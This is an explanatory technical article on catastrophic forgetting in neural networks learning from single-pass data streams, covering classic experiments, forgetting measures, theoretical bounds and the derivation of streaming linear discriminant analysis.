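# Catastrophic forgetting in single-pass streaming learning, and streaming linear discriminant analysis as a remedy

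## The single-pass learning problem

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's large, rapid loss of performance on earlier material when it trains on new material. It is a particular obstacle to learning from a single-pass stream, a sequence of labelled examples that the learner may use only once each, on arrival. A household robot that learns the names of objects from its camera is in roughly this position because the images arrive one after another, it has little room to store them, and its owner may ask about any object at any time. Streaming linear discriminant analysis (SLDA) is a classifier that avoids most of the forgetting in this setting. It keeps a running average for each class and one matrix that describes how examples vary around those averages. It updates these by simple arithmetic, whereas a conventional network adjusts its weights step by step to reduce its error. SLDA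 sits on top of a neural network whose weights no longer change, so its accuracy depends heavily on how well that network suits the classes that arrive.

### One look at each example

*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini et al., 2026) lists the usual constraints on learning from a stream. The learner must process each example only once, using little computation. Its memory must stay fixed or grow more slowly than the stream, and it must be ready to predict at any point.

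Hayes and Kanan (2019), who combined SLDA with a deep image network in *Lifelong Machine Learning with Deep Streaming Linear Discriminant Analysis*, define single-pass streaming by contrast with incremental batch learning. In both, a dataset arrives as a series of batches $B_1, \dots, B_T$, where $B_t$ holds $N_t$ examples. In single-pass streaming, $N_t = 1$, the learner cannot revisit earlier examples, and it can be tested after any example. In incremental batch learning, $N_t$ is large, the learner may loop over the current batch until it has learned it, and it is tested only between batches.

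Most work on deep networks follows the batch scheme, often as class-incremental learning, in which new classes arrive over time and each test covers all the classes seen so far without indicating which group of classes an input comes from. The standard large-scale test uses ImageNet, a collection of over a million internet images in 1,000 categories, which the learner typically receives 100 categories at a time. Hayes and Kanan give the size of such a batch as about 13,000 images, which looks like a slip, since their own figures of 100 categories and about 1,300 images per category give 130,000. If the first picture of a new animal arrives at the start of a batch, a batch learner has no usable knowledge of that animal until the whole batch has come in and the training loops have finished, whereas a streaming learner can use the picture before the next one arrives.

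The term "online continual learning", common in recent papers, covers more than strict single-pass learning. *Online Continual Learning*, a review of 81 methods by Bidaki, Mohammadkhah and colleagues (2025), defines it as training on small batches with a single pass over each task. Cossu and colleagues allow a few training steps on the same small batch. Many of the methods also store old examples and train on them again.

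Single-pass streaming learning combines two separate difficulties. The learner sees each example only once, and the examples may arrive in an awkward order, such as all the cats and then all the dogs. If the examples arrive shuffled, as independent draws from the same distribution (i.i.d. order), only the first difficulty remains. The experiments that first drew attention to catastrophic forgetting were about order, since their networks forgot material even though they could go over it many times.

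### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the best-known of these experiments in 1989. They trained a standard network on the 17 "ones" sums (1 + 1 through 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 through 1 + 9) until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on the 17 "twos" sums alone. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within the first five trials of the new training, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research, describes the experiment.

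The criterion was strict, since an answer counted as correct only if every output unit came within 0.5 of its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg later showed that a network that failed this test could often relearn the old material very quickly, so some of the knowledge had survived in the weights. According to French, however, further work found more complete forgetting.

In 1959, Barnes and Underwood asked volunteers to learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, and then to learn the same syllables with new adjectives. The volunteers forgot the first list gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a similar task, it forgot the first list abruptly. The network learned both lists when they were mixed together during training, so it had enough capacity for both, and the order of training caused the loss.

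Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reached a similar result with networks trained on items one after another and then tested on recognising them. The networks rapidly lost well-learned items as new ones came in. Their ability to tell trained items from new ones also fell or fluctuated as learning went on, although one would expect practice to improve it. Ratcliff tried several variants, including a network with prior learning and one with a context signal, but none solved these problems.

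The addition result is easy to reproduce. *Exploring a Cognitive Architecture for Learning Arithmetic Equations* (2024) reports a rerun with a newer model, in which error on the ones table rose from 0% to 100% after training on the twos.

Forgetting also depends on the network. Ruiz-Garcia (2021), in *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, argues that McCloskey and Cohen's network was memorising sums as separate patterns instead of learning to add. Ruiz-Garcia built a network with 16 adjustable parameters whose structure matches the carrying procedure of binary addition, and trained it on the ones and then the twos. Its error on the ones kept falling while it trained on the twos. This is a rather special case, because a single rule covers both sets of sums, and no such rule is known for tasks like telling cats from dogs. McRae and Hetherington's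 finding, which French also describes, is more general. When they first trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain, catastrophic interference disappeared from later learning in that domain. Preparing a network before the stream begins may therefore prevent much of the forgetting. This may also be true of SLDA, which always starts from a prepared network.

### Splitting the network in two

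McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff all suspected that forgetting comes from the single set of shared weights, because training on a new example changes weights that the old answers depend on. The general problem is called the stability–plasticity dilemma. A network needs plasticity, the capacity to change, to learn anything, and stability to keep what it has learned. Some old knowledge should be forgotten, as when the correct label of a familiar input changes (real drift). In class-incremental learning, however, old labels stay correct, so all of the old knowledge is worth keeping.

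Letting only part of the network learn from the stream can ease the dilemma. The layers of the feature extractor, or backbone, turn an input into a vector of numbers, and the head, or final classifier, turns that vector into a class. Hayes and Kanan write the whole network as $y = F(G(X))$, where $G$ is the extractor and $F$ the head. Their extractor comes from ResNet-18, a fairly small and very common image network, and produces 512 numbers per image. They first train $G$ as usual on an initial set of data, a step called base initialisation, then fix its weights so that only $F$ learns from the stream. The vectors produced by a fixed extractor are called frozen features.

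Their justification is that the early layers of image networks learn similar filters on any large set of natural photographs. This is a better argument for the early layers than for the late ones, but $G$ includes every layer except the last. The ImageNet experiments also make an exception to the single-pass rule. Base initialisation uses 100 of the 1,000 categories, with as many passes as the training needs, and the stream then starts from the beginning of the dataset, so the learner sees those images again.

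Freezing the features does not prevent forgetting by itself, because the part of the network that is still being trained also has to be protected from forgetting old classes. In *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017) used a pre-trained network to extract features from photographs of 200 bird species. They then trained a small network on those features by gradient descent, first on 100 species together and then on one new species at a time. The small network scored perfectly on each species it had just learned, presumably because it gave nearly every picture the newest label. Its accuracy on the original 100 species, averaged over the later sessions, was only 2% of the accuracy of a network trained offline.

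### Families of remedy

Replay stores old examples, or their feature vectors, and mixes them into later training. Bidaki and colleagues found it in 62 of the 81 methods they examined. Penalties on weight change add a term to the training objective that keeps the weights most important to earlier material close to their old values. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Running class statistics, such as counts and averages, replace gradient training of the head, so a new class adds an entry without changing the existing averages.

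SLDA and the simpler nearest class mean classifier both use running statistics. The nearest class mean classifier, which nine of the 81 methods use, assigns an input to the class whose average feature vector is closest.

In the bird experiment, where classes came one at a time, EWC, a penalty method, learned none of the new species and kept only about a tenth of the offline accuracy on the old ones, so it failed on both plasticity and stability. GeppNet, a replay method, kept 63% of the offline accuracy on the old species and averaged 64% accuracy on each new one just after learning it. However, it stored the entire training set, which streaming learning is meant to avoid.

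Penalty methods score much better if the test supplies a task label, which identifies the group of classes the input comes from. Suppose a network learns handwritten digits in pairs: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With a task label it only has to choose between two digits, whereas without one it must choose among all ten and distinguish digits that it never trained on together. The household robot gets no task labels, and class-incremental learning does not allow them.

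### Datasets and measures

Besides ImageNet, research on forgetting often uses two image collections, CORe50 and CIFAR-100. CORe50 consists of 15-second videos of moving objects, filmed under 11 conditions. It has 10 categories with five objects each. Neighbouring frames look alike, as they would in a robot's camera feed. Hayes and Kanan keep one frame per second, which leaves 600 training and 225 test images per category. CIFAR-100 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in 100 classes.

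The simplest measure is final accuracy, the share of test inputs that the learner classifies correctly once the stream has ended. Cossu and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{i,N},$$

where $a_{i,N}$ is the accuracy on the $i$-th group of classes after training on all $N$ groups. ImageNet results often use top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the learner's five best guesses.

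To compute average incremental accuracy, the experimenter tests the learner on everything seen so far after each group of classes, then averages the results. Cossu and colleagues' "average anytime accuracy" uses the same method with far more frequent tests, up to one after every training step.

Both measures mix forgetting with plain difficulty, since 1,000 classes are harder to tell apart than 100 even for a model that forgets nothing. Omega-all tries to separate the two. At each test point $t$ it divides the learner's accuracy $p_t$ by the accuracy $q_t$ of an offline model trained in the ordinary way on all the data up to then, and it averages the ratios over the $T$ test points:

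$$\Omega_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{p_1}{q_1} + \frac{p_2}{q_2} + \dots + \frac{p_T}{q_T}\right).$$

Say the learner scores 90%, 72% and 60% at three test points, and the offline model 90%, 80% and 75%. Then

$$\Omega_{\text{all}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{90}{90} + \tfrac{72}{80} + \tfrac{60}{75}\right)$$
$$= \tfrac{1}{3}\,(1.00 + 0.90 + 0.80) = 0.90.$$

The same run has a final accuracy of 60% and an average incremental accuracy of 74%.

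This is Hayes and Kanan's version. Kemker and colleagues, who introduced the measure, leave out the first test point and divide all the others by the offline accuracy on the first group of classes. If the 90% above is that accuracy, the run scores 0.73, because their formula also lowers the score as the task gets harder. Omega-all values from different papers are not comparable unless the denominators match.

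A method with a higher average score over the stream can also finish with lower accuracy. On ImageNet, Hayes and Kanan report an Omega-all of 0.780 for End-to-End, a batch method with replay, and 0.752 for SLDA, but SLDA had the higher final accuracy.

If CORe50's categories arrive two at a time, a learner that recognises the latest pair perfectly but forgets everything else would score 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 relative to a perfect offline model. These scores average to an Omega-all of about 0.46. Hayes and Kanan measured EWC in this setting, with the frames shuffled within each category. EWC scored 0.893 with task labels, close to the score of 1 that would match the offline model, but only 0.413 without them, slightly worse than a learner that remembers only the last two categories.

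## Mathematical analysis of why gradient training forgets

Kemker and colleagues' bird experiment showed that a classifier trained by gradient descent can forget even when its features are frozen. The arithmetic of a single training step explains most of this forgetting, and why the order of the examples matters so much.

### One step in a softmax head

A softmax head, the usual last layer of a classification network, keeps one weight vector per class. Its score for class $c$ on a feature vector $z$ is the inner product $w_c \cdot z$ (multiply matching entries and add them up). It then converts the scores into probabilities:

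$$p_c = \frac{e^{w_c \cdot z}}{\sum_k e^{w_k \cdot z}}.$$

Training follows the gradient of the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and a B example with features $z_B$ arrives. With learning rate $\eta$, one step gives

$$w_A \leftarrow w_A - \eta(1-p_B)\,z_B, \qquad w_B \leftarrow w_B + \eta(1-p_B)\,z_B,$$

where $p_B$ is the probability that the head gave to B just before the step. Now take an A example with features $z_A$. Its margin is $(w_A - w_B)\cdot z_A$, and the head classifies it correctly if the margin is positive. Putting the new weights into the margin shows that the B example changes it by

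$$-2\,\eta\,(1-p_B)\,(z_A \cdot z_B).$$

The damage is proportional to the overlap $z_A \cdot z_B$, so it vanishes if the two feature vectors are perpendicular, but in practice they rarely are. ResNet-18's features, for instance, are never negative, so the overlap between two images is never negative either. Most heads also have a bias, a constant per class that acts as the weight on an extra feature equal to 1 for every input, and this adds 1 to every overlap.

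Take $z_A = (1, 0.5)$, $z_B = (0.5, 1)$, $w_A - w_B = (1.6, 0.8)$ and $\eta = 0.5$. The overlap is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. At the start the head favours A on both inputs, as it might after a long run of A examples. Then B examples arrive, all with the same features:

| B examples seen | A's margin | B's margin | $1-p_B$ at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | −1.60 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1.17 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
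| 2 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| 4 | −0.22 | 1.18 | 0.24 |

After two B examples, the head classifies both classes correctly, so it has the capacity to represent both. But training continues after an answer is right, because $1-p_B$ never reaches zero, and the fourth example causes A to be misclassified. A single A example at this point would raise A's margin to 0.47 and leave B's at 0.62. A shuffled stream provides such corrections regularly, but none occur when all of A comes before all of B.

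With more than two classes, A's margin over B falls by $\eta\,(1-p_B+p_A)(z_A \cdot z_B)$, where $p_A$ is the probability that the head assigned to A on the B example. A's margin over another old class C changes less, and can rise or fall, because the step lowers the scores of both. The model therefore misclassifies examples of old classes mainly as the newest class, as seems to have happened in the bird experiment.

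### Damage through shared hidden layers

If the extractor also keeps training, a B example changes A's features as well as the head. Let a single linear hidden layer produce the features, $z = Vx$, from an input $x$. The gradient step now changes $V$ too, and to first order A's margin falls by

$$\eta\,(1-p_B)\left[\,2\,(z_A \cdot z_B) + \lVert w_A - w_B \rVert^2\,(x_A \cdot x_B)\right].$$

The first term is the damage from the head, as before. The second comes from the hidden layer and depends on how much the raw inputs overlap. In the example, let $V$ start as the identity matrix, so that the inputs equal the features. A's margin then falls from 2.00 to 0.39, 0.08 and −0.21, so A is misclassified after three B examples. A deep network has a term like this for every layer, and freezing the extractor removes all of them except the head's.

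Both terms are cases of a general rule. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of the losses on A and B with respect to all the weights $\theta$, then a small step on B changes the loss on A by

$$L_A(\theta - \eta g_B) - L_A(\theta) \approx -\eta\; g_A \cdot g_B,$$

so training on B hurts A whenever the two gradients point in opposing directions. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, extended this to a whole run. With a constant learning rate $c$ and $N$ steps on each of $T$ tasks, they bound the expected rise in the training loss of task $i$ by

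$$-\mathcal{G} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta c^2 L^2 N (T-i).$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the sum, over all later steps, of the learning rate times the inner product of the old and new gradients. $L$ bounds the slope of the loss, and $\beta$ bounds how fast its gradient can change. The bound does not require the loss to be convex (bowl-shaped), so it is the most general result on forgetting discussed here. However, a deep network may not have a finite $L$ and $\beta$ that hold for all weights.

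It is only an upper bound, and the experiments show how much the second term can matter. Zheng and colleagues measured $\mathcal{G}$ while training AlexNet, an early image network, on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. With a constant learning rate, $\mathcal{G}$ was large and positive, especially for early tasks. If $\mathcal{G}$ alone determined the change in loss, old tasks would improve, so any forgetting in those runs must come from the curvature that the one-step rule ignores. With a learning rate that kept shrinking across tasks, $-\mathcal{G}$ followed the measured change in loss more closely. Such a schedule also makes the second term small, but it limits learning, which may be why the network forgets little. With 1,000 steps per task, the learning rate at the start of the tenth task is about 9,000 times smaller than at the start of the run. The network also trained on each task for at least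 ten epochs, so these experiments were not single-pass.

### Linear regression as a series of projections

In linear regression, forgetting can be tracked exactly over a long sequence of tasks. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear model with so many weights that each task has infinitely many perfect solutions. It assumes that at least one weight vector, $w^\star$, solves all the tasks. The learner trains on each task until its error on that task is zero, then moves to the next.

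Gradient descent on such a task ends at the solution nearest to where it started. Training on task $t$ therefore projects the current weights onto the set of solutions to task $t$. If $P_t$ is the matrix of that projection, then

$$w_t - w^\star = P_t\,(w_{t-1} - w^\star).$$

Each projection moves the weights to the nearest solution of the new task, which usually does not solve the old one. The learner therefore forgets, even though a projection never increases the distance to $w^\star$.

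With two tasks, forgetting depends on the angle between them. In the simplest case, each task's solutions form a line in a plane, and the two lines cross at an angle $\theta$. After one round of training, the worst-case forgetting, measured as the squared error averaged over both tasks, is $\tfrac{1}{2}\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta$. It is largest at 45°, where it equals 1/8. It is zero at 0°, because identical tasks have the same solutions, and at 90°, because perpendicular tasks involve different directions in weight space. In higher dimensions there are several angles between the tasks, and the learner avoids forgetting for all possible labels only if every angle is 0° or 90°.

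When tasks do not repeat, there is no guarantee that forgetting stays low over a long sequence. Evron and colleagues constructed sequences of $k$ tasks for which forgetting approaches 1, the largest value their scaling allows, as $k$ grows. Neighbouring tasks are similar, so each projection moves the weights only slightly and they stay far from $w^\star$. Most of the tasks are close to the first one and almost at right angles to the last, so the final weights are wrong for nearly all of them.

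Random order rules this out. The same paper proved that if each task is drawn at random, with replacement, from a fixed collection, the expected forgetting after $k$ draws is at most $9(d-r)/k$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $r$ the average number of independent examples per task. With millions of weights, this bound is too loose to be useful. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) removed the dependence on $d$. It showed that fitting a task exactly is equivalent to one step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a modified loss, then used SGD theory to obtain a bound proportional to $1/k^{1/4}$. It also proved a similar bound for shuffled tasks with no repetition, the first proof that shuffling alone prevents catastrophic forgetting in long enough sequences.

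*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) improved the rate to $1/\sqrt{k}$, and Dereziński and Dong reached $1/k$ in 2026. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, gave a simpler proof of the $1/k$ rate that also covers larger step sizes. For 10,000 tasks, ignoring constants, the bound fell from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.0001. It cannot fall much further, because *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) cites a lower bound proportional to $1/k$ for any continual learning scheme. Schliserman and Koren's proof relies on independent draws, which allow tasks to repeat. For a strict single pass, the $1/\sqrt{k}$ bound still applies.

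A deliberately chosen task order can be worse than a random one. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) examines rules that always pick a next task very different from the current one. In one family of examples with only three weights, the loss after a single pass in such an order does not shrink as the number of tasks grows.

These theorems also apply to ordinary single-pass streams, because each task can be a single example. The procedure is then one pass of SGD in which every step fits the current example exactly. However, the theorems assume that one weight vector fits all the data without error, and noisy labels would violate that assumption. They also concern squared error, which can be large even when a classifier gives the right answers. For linear classification, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues proved a $1/k^{1/4}$ rate, provided that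 a single linear classifier can separate all the data.

### Bounds for a single pass

Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, analysed a learner that makes a single pass through the data instead of fitting each task perfectly. It receives $T$ tasks with $n$ examples each, shuffles the examples within each task and takes one gradient step per example. Their sharper result requires the loss on every example to be smooth and strongly convex, where strongly convex means curving upwards by at least some positive amount $\mu$ in every direction. A softmax head on frozen features meets this requirement if training includes a small penalty on large weights, but a network whose hidden layers are also trained does not.

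Each task $i$ then has a single best weight vector $w_i^\star$. The paper defines forgetting as the average increase in squared distance from these old optima, counted from the end of each task to the end of the stream. The proof rests on a recursion for that distance:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert w_t - w_i^\star\rVert^2 \le q\,\mathbb{E}\lVert w_{t-1} - w_i^\star\rVert^2 + (q+2)\,\lVert w_t^\star - w_i^\star\rVert^2 + V, \qquad q = 4(1-\gamma\mu)^n.$$

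The first term carries over the distance from before task $t$, and the second is the pull of the new task's optimum. The step size is $\gamma$, and $V$ is the noise from using one example at a time. The factor 4 is a by-product of the proof, which uses the inequality $\lVert a+b\rVert^2 \le 2\lVert a\rVert^2 + 2\lVert b\rVert^2$ twice. Applying the recursion from task $i$ to the end of the stream and averaging over $i$ gives the bound on forgetting.

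The bound depends on the number of examples per task. Suppose $\gamma\mu = 0.01$. Then $q$ is 1.46 with 100 examples per task, drops below 1 at 138, and is 0.03 at 500. As $q$ approaches zero, the terms from the middle of the stream vanish from the bound, leaving the noise plus twice the average squared distance between the last task's optimum and the earlier ones. This makes sense, because a learner with enough data ends up near the optimum of the last task. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues assumed that the tasks share a solution, whereas here each task has its own optimum, so some forgetting is built in unless the optima coincide. A class-incremental stream that trains a softmax head on one class at a time is closer to the case of separate optima, since the best weights for a run of B examples alone predict B for every similar input.

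The noise term $V$ grows in proportion to $n$, so for large $n$ the bound on forgetting increases with the amount of data per task. I.i.d. sampling theory suggests that this growth comes more from the proof than from the algorithm. The noise term in Schliserman and Koren's bound for SGD with a constant step size and independent examples grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

<br>

The experiments do show more forgetting with more data. Cao and colleagues trained a small network on six versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, each with its pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. As the number of examples per task rose from 1,500 to 5,000, final accuracy fell from 72.5% to 57.9%. With 1,500 examples, accuracy on old tasks rose by an average of 3.0 points after the network had learned them, whereas with 5,000 it fell by an average of 15.6 points. However, more examples also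 mean more gradient steps away from the old weights, so the result does not show that noise is the cause.

The bound depends on both the similarity of the tasks and their order. It gives the distance between any two tasks' optima a non-negative weight, so making tasks less alike never lowers the bound. If $q$ is below 1, the weight is largest for pairs that include the final task, and the bound is lower when similar tasks are far apart, for instance when the last task resembles the first. If $q$ is above 1, the bound is lower when similar tasks are adjacent. Cao and colleagues warn that the result for $q$ above 1 comes from their particular bound, not from a property of SGD, because $q$ depends on how they apply the inequality. In their experiments, performance was slightly better when similar tasks were adjacent.

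Another version of the bound covers losses that are convex but not strongly convex. It is much looser, because it multiplies each squared distance by more than 4, while a learner that moved all the way to the last optimum would add each squared distance only once. The paper gives no matching lower bounds for either version. Distance between weights is also a doubtful proxy for accuracy, because weights can move far in directions that don't affect predictions on the old data. In the linear regression model above, every task has whole subspaces of such directions.

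### Wide networks that barely move

Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, derived explicit bounds for a stylised neural network with a single hidden layer of $m$ units that square their inputs. Gradient descent trains only that layer. Each task consists of four noisy clusters of points. Two clusters on opposite sides of the origin belong to one class, and the two on a perpendicular axis belong to the other, so no straight line separates the classes. The axes of different tasks are also perpendicular.

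The analysis covers the kernel regime, also called the lazy regime. If a network is very wide and training stops early, each weight moves so little that the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. For $K$ tasks in $d$ dimensions, with $n$ examples and $T$ steps of full gradient descent per task, the training loss on task $k$ rises by at most the order of

$$\frac{\eta T\sqrt{K-k}}{d\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\eta T\sqrt{K-k}}{d^2\,\mathrm{polylog}(d)} + \frac{\eta^2T^2K^2}{\sqrt{m}},$$

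up to logarithmic factors.

Some forgetting occurs even between perpendicular tasks, because only their cluster centres are perpendicular. The individual noisy examples overlap by chance, which makes the overlap term in the softmax calculation nonzero and disturbs the old task. These chance overlaps average out with more examples, so the first term shrinks as $n$ grows. The middle term depends on neither $n$ nor $m$, so more data and greater width cannot remove forgetting by themselves.

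Taheri and colleagues find that more data in later tasks reduces forgetting, while Cao and colleagues find that it increases forgetting. The two results differ in what they hold fixed. Taheri and colleagues keep the number of steps $T$ constant as $n$ grows, so each step becomes less noisy, whereas in a single pass every extra example adds a step. Their experiments fit this reading, since raising $T$ from 2,000 to 4,000 at the same $n$ led to more forgetting of the first task as later tasks accumulated. They also trained networks to distinguish handwritten digits, first 0 from 1 and then 2 from 3, and again found that more examples in the second task generally reduced forgetting of the first.

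They also show that, in the kernel regime, a penalty that pulls all weights equally towards their values after the previous task has the same effect as a smaller step size, so it slows forgetting only by slowing learning. This result does not cover elastic weight consolidation, which gives important weights a larger penalty.

The theorem requires a network width on the order of $d^8K^4$, which is about 1.6 billion hidden units for two tasks in ten dimensions. The experiments show similar trends at widths between 100 and 10,000, with little gain from 1,000 to 10,000. Features also hardly change in the kernel regime, which is a more serious restriction for anyone interested in feature extractors. The theory therefore leaves out most of the damage that training can do by altering features, and Taheri and colleagues describe that case as an open problem.

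### Does similarity help or hurt?

The literature gives conflicting answers:

- Ramasesh and colleagues (2021) found in experiments with neural networks that tasks of intermediate similarity cause the most forgetting. Lee and colleagues (2021) derived the same pattern for small networks that learn to imitate other networks.
- Doan and colleagues (2021) concluded from a kernel-regime analysis that forgetting increases as tasks become more aligned.
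- Lin and colleagues (2023) showed for linear models that forgetting need not increase with the distance between the tasks' optima.
- In Cao and colleagues' bounds, a greater distance never helps.

Part of the conflict comes from how many times the tasks are repeated. In the two-line example, tasks at 10° to each other cause forgetting of at most 0.015 after one round, against 0.125 for tasks at 45°. After ten rounds of alternating between the two tasks, forgetting is still 0.008 at 10° but less than a millionth at 45°, because the weights approach the shared solution very slowly when the lines are nearly parallel. Forgetting is therefore worst at intermediate similarity after a single pass, but at high similarity after many. Evron and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Doan and colleagues to a loose upper bound in the latter's work.

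Different meanings of "similar" explain much of the remaining disagreement. The angle between two sets of inputs doesn't measure whether their labels agree, while the distance between optima depends on both inputs and labels. In the linear regression theory, high similarity is harmless after one pass because the shared solution $w^\star$ has limited length, which forces nearly identical inputs to have nearly identical targets. New classes break this condition because two similar breeds of dog, for example, produce similar features but need different labels. The softmax calculation then predicts more damage the more the features overlap. This prediction seems more relevant to class-incremental learning, at least for a head trained by gradient descent.

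### Bayesian learners do not forget

The results so far all measure forgetting by losses or by distances between weights. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines it through a learner's predictions. The learner generates imaginary data from its own predictions and trains on them. These data contain nothing new to the learner, so its predictions should stay the same on average. If the average shifts, the update has destroyed information. The "propensity to forget" is the size of this shift, measured as a divergence between the predictions before training and the average predictions after $k$ imaginary examples.

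A learner that applies Bayes' rule exactly has zero propensity to forget. Suppose it is learning the bias of a coin and starts by treating every bias as equally likely. It predicts heads with probability 1/2. One head would change that to 2/3 and one tail to 1/3. The average of these two values, weighted by the learner's own prediction, is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac12$, the same as before the toss.

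A learner could instead store one number $w$, predict heads with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$, and take a gradient step with learning rate 1 after each toss. At $w = 1$ it predicts heads with probability 0.731. A head raises this to 0.781 and a tail lowers it to 0.567. If heads come up with the probability the learner predicts, the average after one toss is 0.723, slightly less confident than before.

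The general proof for the Bayesian case uses the same averaging. If $p(\theta)$ is the learner's current belief about the parameters and $p(x)$ its prediction for the next observation, then

$$\int p(x)\,p(\theta \mid x)\,dx = \int p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,dx = p(\theta).$$

If a learner's beliefs do not change on average, neither do its predictions, and repeating the argument proves this for any number of steps. The theorem holds even if the learner's model of the world is wrong. It also shows that a learner can change its parameters without forgetting, as a Bayesian learner does with every example. Sanati and colleagues illustrate this with a linear regression in which the same four points arrive in different orders. The exact Bayesian learner ends with the same predictions every time, but gradient descent and a common approximation to Bayes' rule do not.

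Zero forgetting in this sense does not guarantee good accuracy. As Sanati and colleagues point out, a learner that ignores all data also scores zero. The measure also averages over data that the learner itself predicts, and a stream sorted by class may be very different from those predictions. For example, after a hundred tails in a row, the Bayesian learner above will rarely predict heads. It has forgotten nothing by this definition, but it would do badly if heads became common again.

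In experiments with small neural networks, the propensity to forget jumped when the stream switched to new classes, but was above zero even on shuffled data. The networks that trained fastest did not forget the least, so a gradient learner may have to lose some old information to adapt quickly.

Exact Bayesian updating is infeasible for a deep network because the learner would have to track a probability distribution over all of its weights. In some simple models, however, the exact distribution depends on the data only through a few running totals, which a learner can update one example at a time.

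## How streaming linear discriminant analysis works

SLDA uses one of these simple models, which assumes that the feature vectors of each class follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution and that these distributions have the same shape and differ only in their centres. SLDA turns its running totals into single best estimates and ignores the remaining uncertainty about them, so it is not an exact Bayesian learner. However, the totals do not depend on the order in which their terms arrive, so SLDA avoids the order effects of gradient training.

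Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) dates back to a 1936 paper by Ronald Fisher and normally uses all the data at once. Pang, Ozawa and Kasabov adapted LDA to streaming data in *Incremental Linear Discriminant Analysis for Classification of Data Streams* (2005) and tested their version on small datasets and on 1,355 face images of 271 people. Hayes and Kanan posted a version for deep networks in 2019 and published it at a conference workshop in 2020.

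### From Bayes' rule to a linear classifier

Let each feature vector $z$ have $d$ entries, and let there be $K$ classes. Class $k$ has mean $\mu_k$, and all classes share the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a $d \times d$ table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature around its class mean, and the other entries describe how pairs of features vary together. The density of class $k$ at $z$ is the multivariate Gaussian, which Bishop, in *The Gaussian Distribution*, writes as

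$$p(z \mid k) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2}} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)\right).$$

The inverse $\Lambda = \Sigma^{-1}$ is the precision matrix. If a fraction $\pi_k$ of all examples belong to class $k$, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the class once $z$ is known:

$$p(k \mid z) = \frac{\pi_k\, p(z \mid k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p(z \mid j)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every class. So is the factor in front of the exponential, because the classes share $\Sigma$. Taking logarithms and dropping both leaves

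$$-\tfrac12 (z-\mu_k)^\top \Lambda (z-\mu_k) + \log \pi_k$$
$$= -\tfrac12 z^\top \Lambda z + \mu_k^\top \Lambda z - \tfrac12 \mu_k^\top \Lambda \mu_k + \log \pi_k.$$

The term $-\tfrac12 z^\top \Lambda z$ does not involve $k$, so it cannot affect which class wins. What remains is a linear score $w_k \cdot z + b_k$ with

$$w_k = \Lambda \mu_k, \qquad b_k = -\tfrac12\, \mu_k \cdot \Lambda \mu_k + \log \pi_k.$$

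Quadratic discriminant analysis gives each class its own covariance, so the quadratic term does not cancel and the boundaries between classes are curved. It needs $K$ covariance matrices instead of one.

The SLDA score has the same form as the score of a softmax head with a bias, and applying softmax to the SLDA scores gives exactly $p(k \mid z)$. In a softmax head, however, each B example changes $w_A$ directly, whereas SLDA computes $w_A$ from A's mean and the shared matrix.

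*XLDA* (Shah, Veerendranath and colleagues, 2023) uses this correspondence in reverse. It treats the weights of a trained softmax layer as class means and sets $\Sigma$ to the identity matrix. The converted classifier lost 0.04 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, but 9.1 points on a dataset of about 80,000 landmarks.

If the Gaussian assumption holds and the estimates are correct, no classifier makes fewer errors on average than LDA. *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (Rao, Ha and colleagues, 2026) notes this for the broader family that includes LDA. The assumption can't hold exactly for ResNet-18, because its features are never negative. Rao and colleagues cite studies that found the features of large pre-trained vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, to be roughly Gaussian within each class. LDA can also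 be justified without the Gaussian assumption. Pang and colleagues define it as a search for the directions in which the class means are far apart relative to the spread within each class.

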